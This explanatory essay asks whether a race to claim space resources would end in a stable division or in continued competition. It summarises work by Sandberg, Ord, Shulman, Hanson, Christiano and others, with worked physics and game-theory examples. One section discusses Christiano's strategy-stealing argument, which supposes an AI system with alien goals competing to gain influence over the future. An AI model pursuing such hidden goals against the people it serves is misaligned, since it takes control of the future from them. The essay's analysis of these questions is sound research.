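# Would a race for space and its resources end in a stable settlement? The arguments, and the record of past arms races

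## What it means for a race for resources to end

A resource race is a contest in which rivals hurry to claim resources that nobody yet holds. Writers on the long-term future apply the idea to outer space, where the resources are the matter of the solar system and of other stars, and the energy those stars give off. The contestants could be states, companies or powers run by AI systems. Such a race might be short and end in a lasting division, it might continue indefinitely, or one contestant might take everything. People disagree about which outcome is most likely, partly because they disagree about technology and strategy, and partly because they disagree about what has to stop before a race counts as over.

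Suppose two powers in the solar system can each build a machine that copies itself. One power fires a machine at another star, where it lands on an asteroid, mines it, builds solar collectors and a factory, and makes more machines. *Space governance*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the process to an acorn that turns earth and sunlight into an oak, which produces more acorns. One successful landing is enough to claim a star, so much depends on which power lands first.

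In *Space races*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2018) analysed a contest between two powers that start from the same place at the same time. In the simplest case, the power with more resources wins by sending probes of the same mass to the same stars as its rival and using its surplus to make them faster. But the weaker power can sometimes win by delaying its launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger power commits 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years, while its rival, launching at once, would need 361. If the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering material from nearer stars, it can arrive first, after 214 years at best. Sandberg considers this a blunder by the stronger power, which could have taken the nearer stars itself.

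Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star, because an owner facing defeat could destroy the star's resources and leave the invader with a loss. The contest would then end once every star had an owner. If that assumption is wrong, the first to arrive would still have to defend their stars after all of them had been claimed.

### Four endings

At least four things can end in a race for resources, and they need not end together. The grab for unclaimed resources ends when everything within reach has an owner. An arms race, in which each rival builds up military power in response to the other's build-up, ends when the rivals stop responding this way. Political rivalry ends when the powers no longer treat each other as threats. Selection for competitiveness ends when a group's talent for expanding or fighting no longer affects how much of the future it makes up.

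A race can end in one sense and continue in another, as an invented case shows. Two powers, Arden and Brule, divide a hundred star systems. After three centuries Arden holds 55 and Brule holds 45, so there are none left to claim. Each still spends a fifth of its output on warships because it sees the other doing so. Each also spies on the other and courts the other's allies. Within Arden, the central government gives larger budgets to the governors who raise output fastest, and after some generations everyone in office cares about little else. The map has not changed in all that time, so a historian who saw only the map would call the race settled, even though the budgets show that the competition has continued.

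### Competition as an equilibrium

Game theorists call a situation an equilibrium when no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. An equilibrium is stable if the parties' own interests bring them back to it after a small disturbance, but even a stable equilibrium need not be peaceful.

Suppose Arden and Brule each produce 100 units a year, and arming costs 20. A power that arms while the other does not can extort 30 from it. If neither arms, each keeps 100. If both arm, each keeps 80. If only Arden arms, it ends up with 110 and Brule with 70. Arden therefore does better by arming whether Brule stays unarmed (110 against 100) or arms (80 against 70), and the same is true for Brule. So both arm every year, and together they spend 40 units on weapons that gain neither of them anything. This permanent competition is a stable equilibrium, since a side that cuts back in a bad year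 has every reason to rearm in the next.

A stable settlement is a division of resources or power that no party gains by upsetting and that survives ordinary shocks. Under such a settlement, both sides may arm heavily while the border between them stays perfectly secure.

Repeated dealings can sometimes make the better outcome possible. Suppose each power disarms on the understanding that it will rearm permanently if the other cheats. A power that cheats then gains 10 units this year but loses 20 in every later year, so it does worse by cheating if it values next year's output at more than a third of this year's. Distance makes the agreement harder to sustain. If news of cheating takes ten years to cross between stars, the cheat gains 10 units a year for ten years before the losses begin, and the agreement holds only if both powers value each year's output at about 90 per cent or more of the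 previous year's. With a delay of a century, the threshold is about 99 per cent.

### How much there is to claim

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the power a civilisation could draw on at different scales, measuring it mainly by starlight.

| What a civilisation uses | Power in watts |
| --- | --- |
| Humanity's present supply | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
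| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Every galaxy still within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

The Sun gives off some thirty trillion times the power that humanity now uses, so even a race confined to the solar system would be over an enormous prize. A race beyond it could be over far more, since Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, are within reach.

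That stock is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light bound for a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that grows as it travels. On a map of the galaxies' present positions, light covers a distance of c dt / a(t) in a short time dt, where a(t) is the size of space relative to its present size. On the standard model of cosmology, a(t) eventually doubles every 12 billion years, so light then covers only half as much of the map in each 12 billion years as it did in the 12 billion before. These shrinking distances add up to a finite total, which is 16.5 billion light years for light leaving today, and nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach a galaxy beyond that distance. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) restricts it to universes whose expansion accelerates. Because volume grows with the cube of distance,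 a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at close to light speed.

The boundary also closes in, putting about three more galaxies out of reach every year. Waiting a million years would mean losing about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord sees no real reason to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster or safer by one part in five billion. The pressure to hurry therefore comes almost entirely from rivals. The expansion of the universe would eventually end any contest between clusters of galaxies, because after roughly 150 billion years each cluster loses contact with all the others.

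Cosmologists are less sure of this picture than they were when Ord wrote. In March 2025 DESI, a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, is weakening. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists the evidence as 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which data analysts combine with DESI's, or 3.1 to 3.3 after a recalibration of the supernova measurements. Physicists usually want five before claiming a discovery. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model to such data and found a 93.8 per cent probability, given the chosen data and starting assumptions, that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misread its results, according to Schilling's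 interview with him in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026).

Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the expansion is still speeding up. Ord's limit would survive a modest departure from the standard model. It would no longer apply if dark energy weakened enough for acceleration to stop permanently, though Ord expects that an expanding civilisation would then eventually meet others coming the opposite way. If the universe collapsed, civilisations would face a deadline instead of Ord's limit.

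### What it would take to launch

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the resources needed to send machines to other galaxies. They wanted to know why nobody has seen any aliens, because if humanity could do this easily, other civilizations should have been able to do it long ago. They assumed a self-copying machine of 30 grams, and took a 500-tonne design from 1980 as the upper limit. The machines would be launched by electromagnetic guns in space, powered by a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun.

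Stopping is the hard part. Each probe has to carry the rocket that slows it down, and the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it needs:

m₀ / m₁ = exp[ (c/u) × artanh(v/c) ]

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ the mass that arrives, v the speed the probe must lose, and u the effective speed of the exhaust. For a fusion engine, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 8 per cent of the speed of light. Stopping a 30-gram machine from 80 per cent of light speed takes a rocket of nearly 14 tonnes. From 99 per cent it takes more than a billion tonnes, which is why they paired each type of engine with a different speed.

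The six hours in the title is the time needed to launch all the probes of the fusion design. At 80 per cent of light speed, they could reach 762 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's. Sending two probes to each galaxy, in case one hits dust, requires 1.52 billion probes, and launching them all takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors deliver a third of that power to the guns and the guns waste half of it, the launch takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

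| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g machine | Launch time, 500 t machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These figures describe what known physics permits, and nobody has built such a system. Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as their most vulnerable assumptions. With ten times as many large dust grains, travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic. But even if the launches took 11,400 years rather than six hours, they would be brief compared with journeys that last billions of years, and they could still decide who gets nearly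 everything.

A head start would decide the race only if nobody could overtake. Sandberg calculates that on a trip of a billion light years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later. Better probes could therefore keep passing older ones until technological maturity, the hypothetical point after which no important technology remains to be invented.

Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that their flight plan gives evolution little chance to favour colonists who care only about expanding. Their probes fly straight to their targets, and two or three generations would be enough to settle every reachable star. This argument applies only to the journey, and competition among the settlers after they arrive could continue for as many generations as time allows.

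### Holding territory and keeping promises

Whether the first division of the stars would last depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it. When holding is far easier, conditions are defence-dominant, and even a weak owner can keep what it has. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage on Earth. It argues that star systems could plausibly give them a permanent one. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the openness of space would instead favour attackers.

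Another obstacle is a commitment problem, in which rivals cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain once their relative power changes. Suppose a war between Arden and Brule would ruin ten of their hundred systems and give the other ninety to the winner. Arden would win today with a probability of 0.7, so it can expect 63 systems from fighting. Brule can expect only 27, so it would rather concede 65 than fight. But Brule is growing faster, and in a century the odds will have reversed. Brule will then demand at least the 63 systems it could expect from a war, leaving Arden at most 37. Brule can promise today not to do this, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. If Arden cares mainly about the long run, it will therefore attack now, even though both sides would prefer an enforceable 65–35 split.

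Forethought suggests that AI might provide the missing way to bind two powers to an agreement. They could design all their military and police systems to obey a shared treaty, provided each could verify what the other had built. Verification would require much better methods than exist today for determining an AI system's aims from its inner workings.

Rapid progress in AI is also why people are asking about a space race now. Forethought expects that AI able to match human abilities could drive explosive technical development over decades, or even years, and that settling other stars could become possible surprisingly soon afterwards.

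There are three main views of how a race for space would turn out. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, expects a short race and then a stable division, because owners could defend their claims and would gain little by fighting over them. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled a frontier on which the fastest colonists keep displacing the rest, so competition continues and uses up much of the resources at stake. The third view is that one competitor wins outright, because an early lead, perhaps in building a Dyson swarm, grows until no rival can resist it.

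## The view that the race would be short and end in a stable division

Carl Shulman made the case for a short race in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy and interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they create little happiness and may even create misery. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly the same speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to building the society they want.

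This works only if the unclaimed territory runs out, if having a goal besides expansion barely slows the Eudaimonians, and if they still have that goal after the journey. They must also be patient enough to put off what they want and able to defend what they have claimed.

### A frontier that closes

In an endless universe full of unclaimed galaxies, any handicap would eventually be decisive. Suppose the two home stars are ten light years apart and the Eudaimonians travel slower than the Locusts by one part in a trillion. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead, and would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and claimed nearly everything else. But to gain even ten light years, the Locusts would have to travel ten trillion. Ord calculated that light leaving today can reach no farther than 16.5 billion light years, about 600 times less than that.

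According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond that limit.

Other civilisations could limit expansion sooner. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out where the domains of two expanding civilisations would meet, and found that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation would mean some limit on the observer's own future expansion. Such a meeting would end the race for unclaimed galaxies even if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, though both sides would then have a border to defend.

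If dark energy is weakening, a permanent horizon is less certain, but physicists disagree about which models fit the evidence. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) finds that the simple kind of field that would cause the collapse Gialamas describes is among the least well-supported possibilities.

Even if the launches take only hours or millennia, the journeys would take far longer. Ord calculates that travellers moving at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies in range and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent of them. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so the colonists' goals would have to last for several times its present age.

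### The cost of carrying a goal

A self-copying probe needs maps of the sky, a large technical library and an AI system to run it. Shulman guessed that this might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do after colonisation might add a billionth to that, since they could be as brief as an order to obey later messages from home. The memory is also a small part of the probe, which needs engines, shielding and a factory. If memory makes up a thousandth of the probe's mass, the instructions add one part in a trillion to the total.

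Shulman assumed that this would slow the probe by about the same proportion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall only 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to light speed. Shulman expected chance to matter far more, since stars are unevenly spaced and some probes will hit debris.

The assumption about speed is, if anything, too pessimistic. In Sandberg's analysis, launching a probe of mass m at speed v takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If the energy is fixed and the mass rises by a small fraction δ, the speed falls by the fraction δ / [γ(γ + 1)]. At 80 per cent of light speed, γ is 5/3, so a 1 per cent increase in mass reduces the speed by less than a quarter of 1 per cent.

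How small the penalty must be depends on how far apart the rivals start. Suppose they start ten light years apart, launch at the same moment and fly straight to galaxies 10 billion light years away, spread evenly over the sky. The Eudaimonians start closer to half of these galaxies. If they lag by g light years at that distance, they arrive first at a share of (1 − g/10)/2. A lag of 0.01 light years leaves them with 49.95 per cent. But a penalty of one part in a billion would make the lag ten light years, and they would then reach any of those galaxies first only by luck. The instructions must therefore be very light, and Shulman's estimate is within the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

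### Keeping the goal intact

Living things evolve partly because they copy their genes imperfectly. If probes copied their goals with errors, some would come to care more about expanding, and their descendants would gradually fill the frontier. Shulman answered that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any differences.

Suppose a probe keeps three copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a given digit wrong. A majority vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of failure falls to about one in a hundred million billion. These figures assume that the faults are independent, so a design flaw common to every copy would defeat the method.

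Error correction protects the text of the instructions, but settlers that learn and redesign themselves might still come to interpret that text differently. In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a safeguard for an AI system that enforces a constitution. The system's owners would store copies of it in several places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

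Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects values to change anyway. Evolution puts little pressure on human values today, apart from cases such as the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation, yet values drift considerably between generations. This is weaker evidence about machines, because people cannot copy their values into their children. A civilisation that could copy its values might still not do so, either because it expected its descendants to be wiser or because nobody thought to fix the goals before launch.

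### Competing first and spending later

Even with the same engines, the Eudaimonians could fall behind if the Locusts were willing to destroy more to go faster. The Locusts might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes that help the leading probes go very slightly faster. Robin Hanson calls this "burning the commons", meaning that the racers use up most of the resources at stake on the race itself. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would have to do some of it too, wherever it gained them more than it used up. But as the accessible universe filled up, there would be fewer places left to win, and anyone who wanted to use the last galaxies would have no reason to burn them.

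Physics also limits what burning can buy. Sandberg considers a civilisation that turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The probes' speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²)

Burning half the mass gives 87 per cent of light speed, and burning 90 per cent gives 99.5 per cent. Burning 99 per cent adds only another half a per cent of light speed and leaves a tenth as many probes. Heat also limits speed, because gas between the stars strikes a fast probe like a beam of radiation. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

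A speed advantage of half a per cent still matters in a race, because over a billion light years it gets a probe there about five million years earlier. The patient side therefore has to match its rival until both reach the same top speed. Below that speed, the side with more resources can reach every target first, so the race would produce one winner instead of a division. Sandberg finds that once both sides' probes reach top speed, neither side has an advantage. The two sides may then gamble on probes that are quite likely to fail, and the richer side can push the poorer one into taking the worse risks.

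In a comment replying to Shulman, Hanson agreed that a group holding a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of whatever resources remained unburned. But he said the group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each stopping place until it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He wrote that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

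That is a good answer about the probe, but the people who launch it must still choose patience and build it into the design. Shulman thought they would have reason to, because launching the first probes takes a huge effort and few people would support machines that only copy themselves. But under Hanson's conditions, a group without a large share of the early frontier gets little, no matter how patient it is.

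### Whether selection favours patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the argument from space to competition in general. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore behave, for a long time, much like a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and selection will do little to favor one over the other. Many people expect instead that competition will strip away every value except self-interest.

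On this view, animals and human organisations have behaved differently because they plan badly over long periods and pass on their values unreliably. Machines could remove both limits. Selection would then favour patience, as it does among investors. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5 per cent a year. If one spends 4 per cent of their fortune each year and the other spends 1 per cent, the more patient investor will own 99.7 per cent of their combined wealth after two centuries.

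Tomasik accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive this kind of competition, but doubts that looking further ahead would help them displace rivals who are merely strategic. Companies and rich people already have great influence over governments, and caring about events a million years away seems unlikely to help anyone dislodge them. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would also care about the distant future as much as any altruist does.

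Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which that group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. Crawford starts with 1 per cent of people who care about the long run and have broadly Christiano's values. If they spread at a rate of 1.5 and everyone else at 1, they make up 10 per cent after five steps and 60 per cent after ten. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the long run but want something Christiano would find terrible. They begin at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The group with Christiano's values then peaks at about 20 per cent after eight steps. By the twentieth step it is back to about 1 per cent, and nearly everyone else is a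 fanatic.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever, and uses the model to show how much depends on rates that nobody can estimate. He also argues that careful altruists may hesitate while others act, because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and that they might change their own values on reflection. People with short-term aims have fewer reasons to hold back, and they can still make lasting changes.

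These objections weaken Christiano's hope for a good future more than Shulman's prediction of a short race. Patient fanatics would also expand quickly and keep what they had claimed. Crawford's groups can keep growing at each other's expense only because, for most of the paper, he assumes that no one locks in their values. His model therefore fits the period before a division better than the period after it, provided each owner can also keep rival values from spreading inside its borders.

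### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later generalized the idea behind Shulman's story as the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI system with alien goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an equivalent one to gain flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

Suppose such an AI system controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 equal groups, each using the AI system's strategy. By symmetry, all hundred contestants should expect equal shares, so humans should expect to end up with 99 per cent of the resources. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, who made it for contests over a fixed total. It works only for majorities, because a small group cannot copy a strategy that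 depends on having many allies.

Christiano regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make an AI system pursue their goals at all, so they could not copy a strategy of building a powerful one. Another is that people want things besides influence. If an AI system with 1 per cent of all resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, it accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort.

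Threats are a more serious problem for a settlement in space, because they mean the total is no longer fixed. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1 per cent of the population threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. The other 99 per cent cannot do the same, since they care about what would be lost. A power that valued its rival's star systems only as targets would have a similar advantage if the rival wanted them to flourish.

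### Keeping what each side has claimed

Nothing described so far would stop the winners of the first race from starting another over territory that already had owners. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked why several immortal powers with conflicting values, if they all survived, would not fight forever or until one destroyed the others. Reliable copying of goals makes the problem worse, because rivals whose goals never change would keep their reasons to fight.

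MacAskill's answer depends on star systems being much easier to defend than to capture. If that remains true up to and beyond technological maturity, when no new weapon can change that, each owner can keep its share indefinitely. Owners might trade systems or give some away, but their final holdings would still depend heavily on their initial shares. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that defence would dominate in space.

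A settlement might not need perfect defences at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure it for another twenty, and those twenty to secure it for forty. Two powers that share a border could prolong a settlement in the same way, if each used the time to strengthen its defences and neither found a better way to attack.

A lasting division could still be unfair. MacAskill observes that under a rule of finders keepers, whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins could hold on to that power forever. An auction would let the richest do the same. But the two rules could divide the stars very differently. Suppose Arden has 55 per cent of the wealth and Brule has 45. If each spends all of it in an auction, Brule gets about 45 per cent of the stars. In an open race below the speed limit, Arden could reach every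 star first and leave Brule with nothing.

MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, which would make the division more unequal under either rule. A more principled way of dividing the stars might avoid this, but any mistakes in it would last as long as the division. A stable border also wouldn't improve what each side did with its share. Shulman noted that even if the Eudaimonians and the Locusts split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be only half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had it all.

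## The view that competition would continue

Shulman's patient colonists get a lasting share only if they are still near the front when the unclaimed stars run out. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) had already given a reason to doubt that they would be. It modelled how colonists would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. Hanson wanted to help astronomers know what to look for when they search for aliens, but the model also applies to humanity's descendants.

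In the model, a seed lands at an oasis, such as a star with useful material around it, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce claims to empty stars against rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them.

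### Why only the fastest stay in front

Each colony decides how long to grow before launching, and how fast, how far and how well protected its seeds will be. The average number of its seeds that survive the flight is

G = R(s) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)]

R(s) is the amount of resources the colony can devote to seeds after growing for s years. C is the amount needed to launch one seed at speed v with hardness h, where hardness is how well the seed withstands dust and radiation. A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive a flight of x light years. If a full generation, from one landing to the next, lasts T years, the colony's descendants advance at an average speed of x/T. Hanson looks for the leading-edge strategy that maximizes this speed while keeping G at 1 or more.

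Suppose the oases are ten light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. A new colony has the resources to launch one seed, and this number doubles every ten years. One seed in 512 survives the flight. A colony that launches after 80 years sends 256 seeds, so its line tends to die out. One that launches after 90 years sends 512 seeds, and on average one survives. One that waits 100 years has two survivors on average, so its line doubles in every generation. But the 90-year line advances ten light years every 110 years, while the 100-year line takes 120 years to go as far. After 110,000 years, the faster line has gone 10,000 light years and the slower one is more than 800 light years behind.

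Hanson's first result is that, at a stable leading edge, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. If two survived, some colonists could launch slightly earlier, still keep up their numbers, and pull ahead of everyone else. Colonists also fall behind if they spend on anything except the race. A colony that gives half its resources to art or comfort needs ten more years to build 512 seeds, and so loses ground just as the 100-year line does. Shulman's colonists try to avoid falling behind by spending almost nothing on their goal until the race is over.

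### How long colonists stay and what they burn

The fastest strategy can involve a long stay at each oasis. Hanson shows that if every light year of flight is equally dangerous, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until growth at their oasis begins to slow. In the example, two stays of 90 years and two flights of ten light years carry a line of colonists 20 light years in 220 years. Apart from the time spent stopping and starting, one stay of 180 years followed by one flight of 20 light years takes just as long, because the colony then has 512 × 512 seeds and needs that many for one to survive. The single long flight is faster overall because the colonists have to stop and start again only once.

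Hanson infers that colonists who behaved this way would not begin racing for other stars in earnest until growth within the solar system had begun to slow.

Since most seeds die on the way, colonists also devote many resources to protecting them. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, doubling its hardness raises the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again raises them to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore use up to a million times as many resources per seed to get the first improvement.

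In Hanson's model, some colonists fall behind by chance and find that others have taken many of the good oases. Each generation behind the edge stays longer before launching and falls further back, although its numbers grow. As empty oases become scarcer, colonists try to land at poorer ones. They will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they will not accept slow growth at a poor oasis.

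Even so, burning the commons can leave some resources unused. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever supports fast growth, which might include asteroids with the right elements and good access to starlight. The trunks could include most of a star's light and mass, if collecting them takes too long to be worthwhile. A wave of colonists could therefore have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left it looking empty and unused. Hanson gives no figure for the share of resources that would be used up, and people who accept much of his reasoning disagree widely about it.

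The resources that the first wave of colonists leaves behind could also become the prize in another race. Hanson accepts that slower colonists might follow and live on them, and he calls his neglect of these colonists perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis. If they set out from the same place at the same time as the first wave and moved at 79 per cent of its speed, they would cover about half its volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. The race for a region's asteroids could end long before the race for its starlight began.

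### Those who stay behind

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described what life might be like in such a race a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Colonists at the frontier grow as fast as they can, regardless of what happens to their oasis after their seeds have left. Those who have fallen behind trade a moderate speed for a chance at a very high one. Hanson also suggests that fierce competition could favour close cooperation within groups. A group might keep outsiders away from its whole path of settlement and make sure that its own seeds never head for the same oasis.

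He also looked more closely at the region behind the frontier. A line of colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few members at an oasis for good. Those few could develop the oasis and then resettle the abandoned ones nearby, until they filled the nearly empty region.

Hanson assumes that travel between stars takes so many resources that an invader would use far more to conquer even a moderately developed oasis than it could gain. The first settlers of an oasis could therefore repel invaders indefinitely. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so those who stay could have more or less arbitrary values. Hanson leaves open whether selection would eventually begin again among them.

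Hanson and Shulman both expect owners to keep what they have settled, so both expect a lasting division behind the frontier, but they disagree about who would own it. Shulman expects patient colonists to get nearly as much as anyone else. Hanson expects the stars to go to the descendants of whichever frontier colonists happened to leave settlers behind, while the race continues farther out.

The argument depends heavily on how many generations selection acts over. Hanson assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light years in one voyage, so colonists have to keep stopping. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in hops of ten light years would take 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights to other galaxies would take only two or three generations, perhaps too few for selection to remove the patient colonists.

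Hanson claims little certainty for his picture. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants, and offers the analysis as a baseline to compare other possibilities against.

### When it becomes too late to coordinate

The most important assumption is that our descendants fail to coordinate. Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years and ensures that all colonists have nearly the same aims. If those colonists wanted to expand slowly, they would, because they would have no faster rivals.

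Hanson thinks there is a limited period in which to arrange this. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped pursuers can overtake anyone who breaks the rules and leaves early. Suppose a group departs at 80 per cent of light speed and the government sends pursuers after it ten years later. The pursuers catch the group in 80 years if engines have improved enough for them to reach 90 per cent, but never catch it if engines have stopped improving. Long-range weapons also become easier to dodge as the distance grows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them.

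Hanson's two papers together imply that the temptation to break an agreement would be strongest just as the power to enforce it was fading. The slowdown in growth that makes pursuit harder also makes leaving worthwhile in the 1998 model.

### Three ways to stop competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, asks more generally what could stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might still be good. A market that a government deliberately creates does not make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied.

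His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

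If this reading is right, competition for territory can change how nearly everyone lives, even for the worse, without anyone deciding that it should. The Stone Age example is weaker evidence that the same would happen in space, because people then had no means of coordinating across a continent, and Assadi accepts that future technology might make that kind of coordination possible.

Some hunter-gatherers escaped the change. Assadi suggests that the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea gave them a strong defensive advantage, which is one of three things Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many independent powers.

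A world government could ban practices that help a group compete but make life worse, though it would have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can still support life.

Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves, which was possible because they shared one stretch of coast and could watch each other every day. Colonists light years apart could not monitor each other this way.

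Distant rivals might instead build machines together to enforce a treaty, much as Forethought suggests. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest as a reason for caution. It asked entrants to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

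### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi finds it difficult to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of the three conditions. Anyone who thinks it would be impossible can calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

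Assadi recommends no particular numbers, so these are only an illustration. Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance that there will be no lasting world government. If there is none, they give a 60 per cent chance that coordination will also fail. If both fail, they give a 50 per cent chance that defence will have no strong advantage. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the minimum falls to about 19 per cent.

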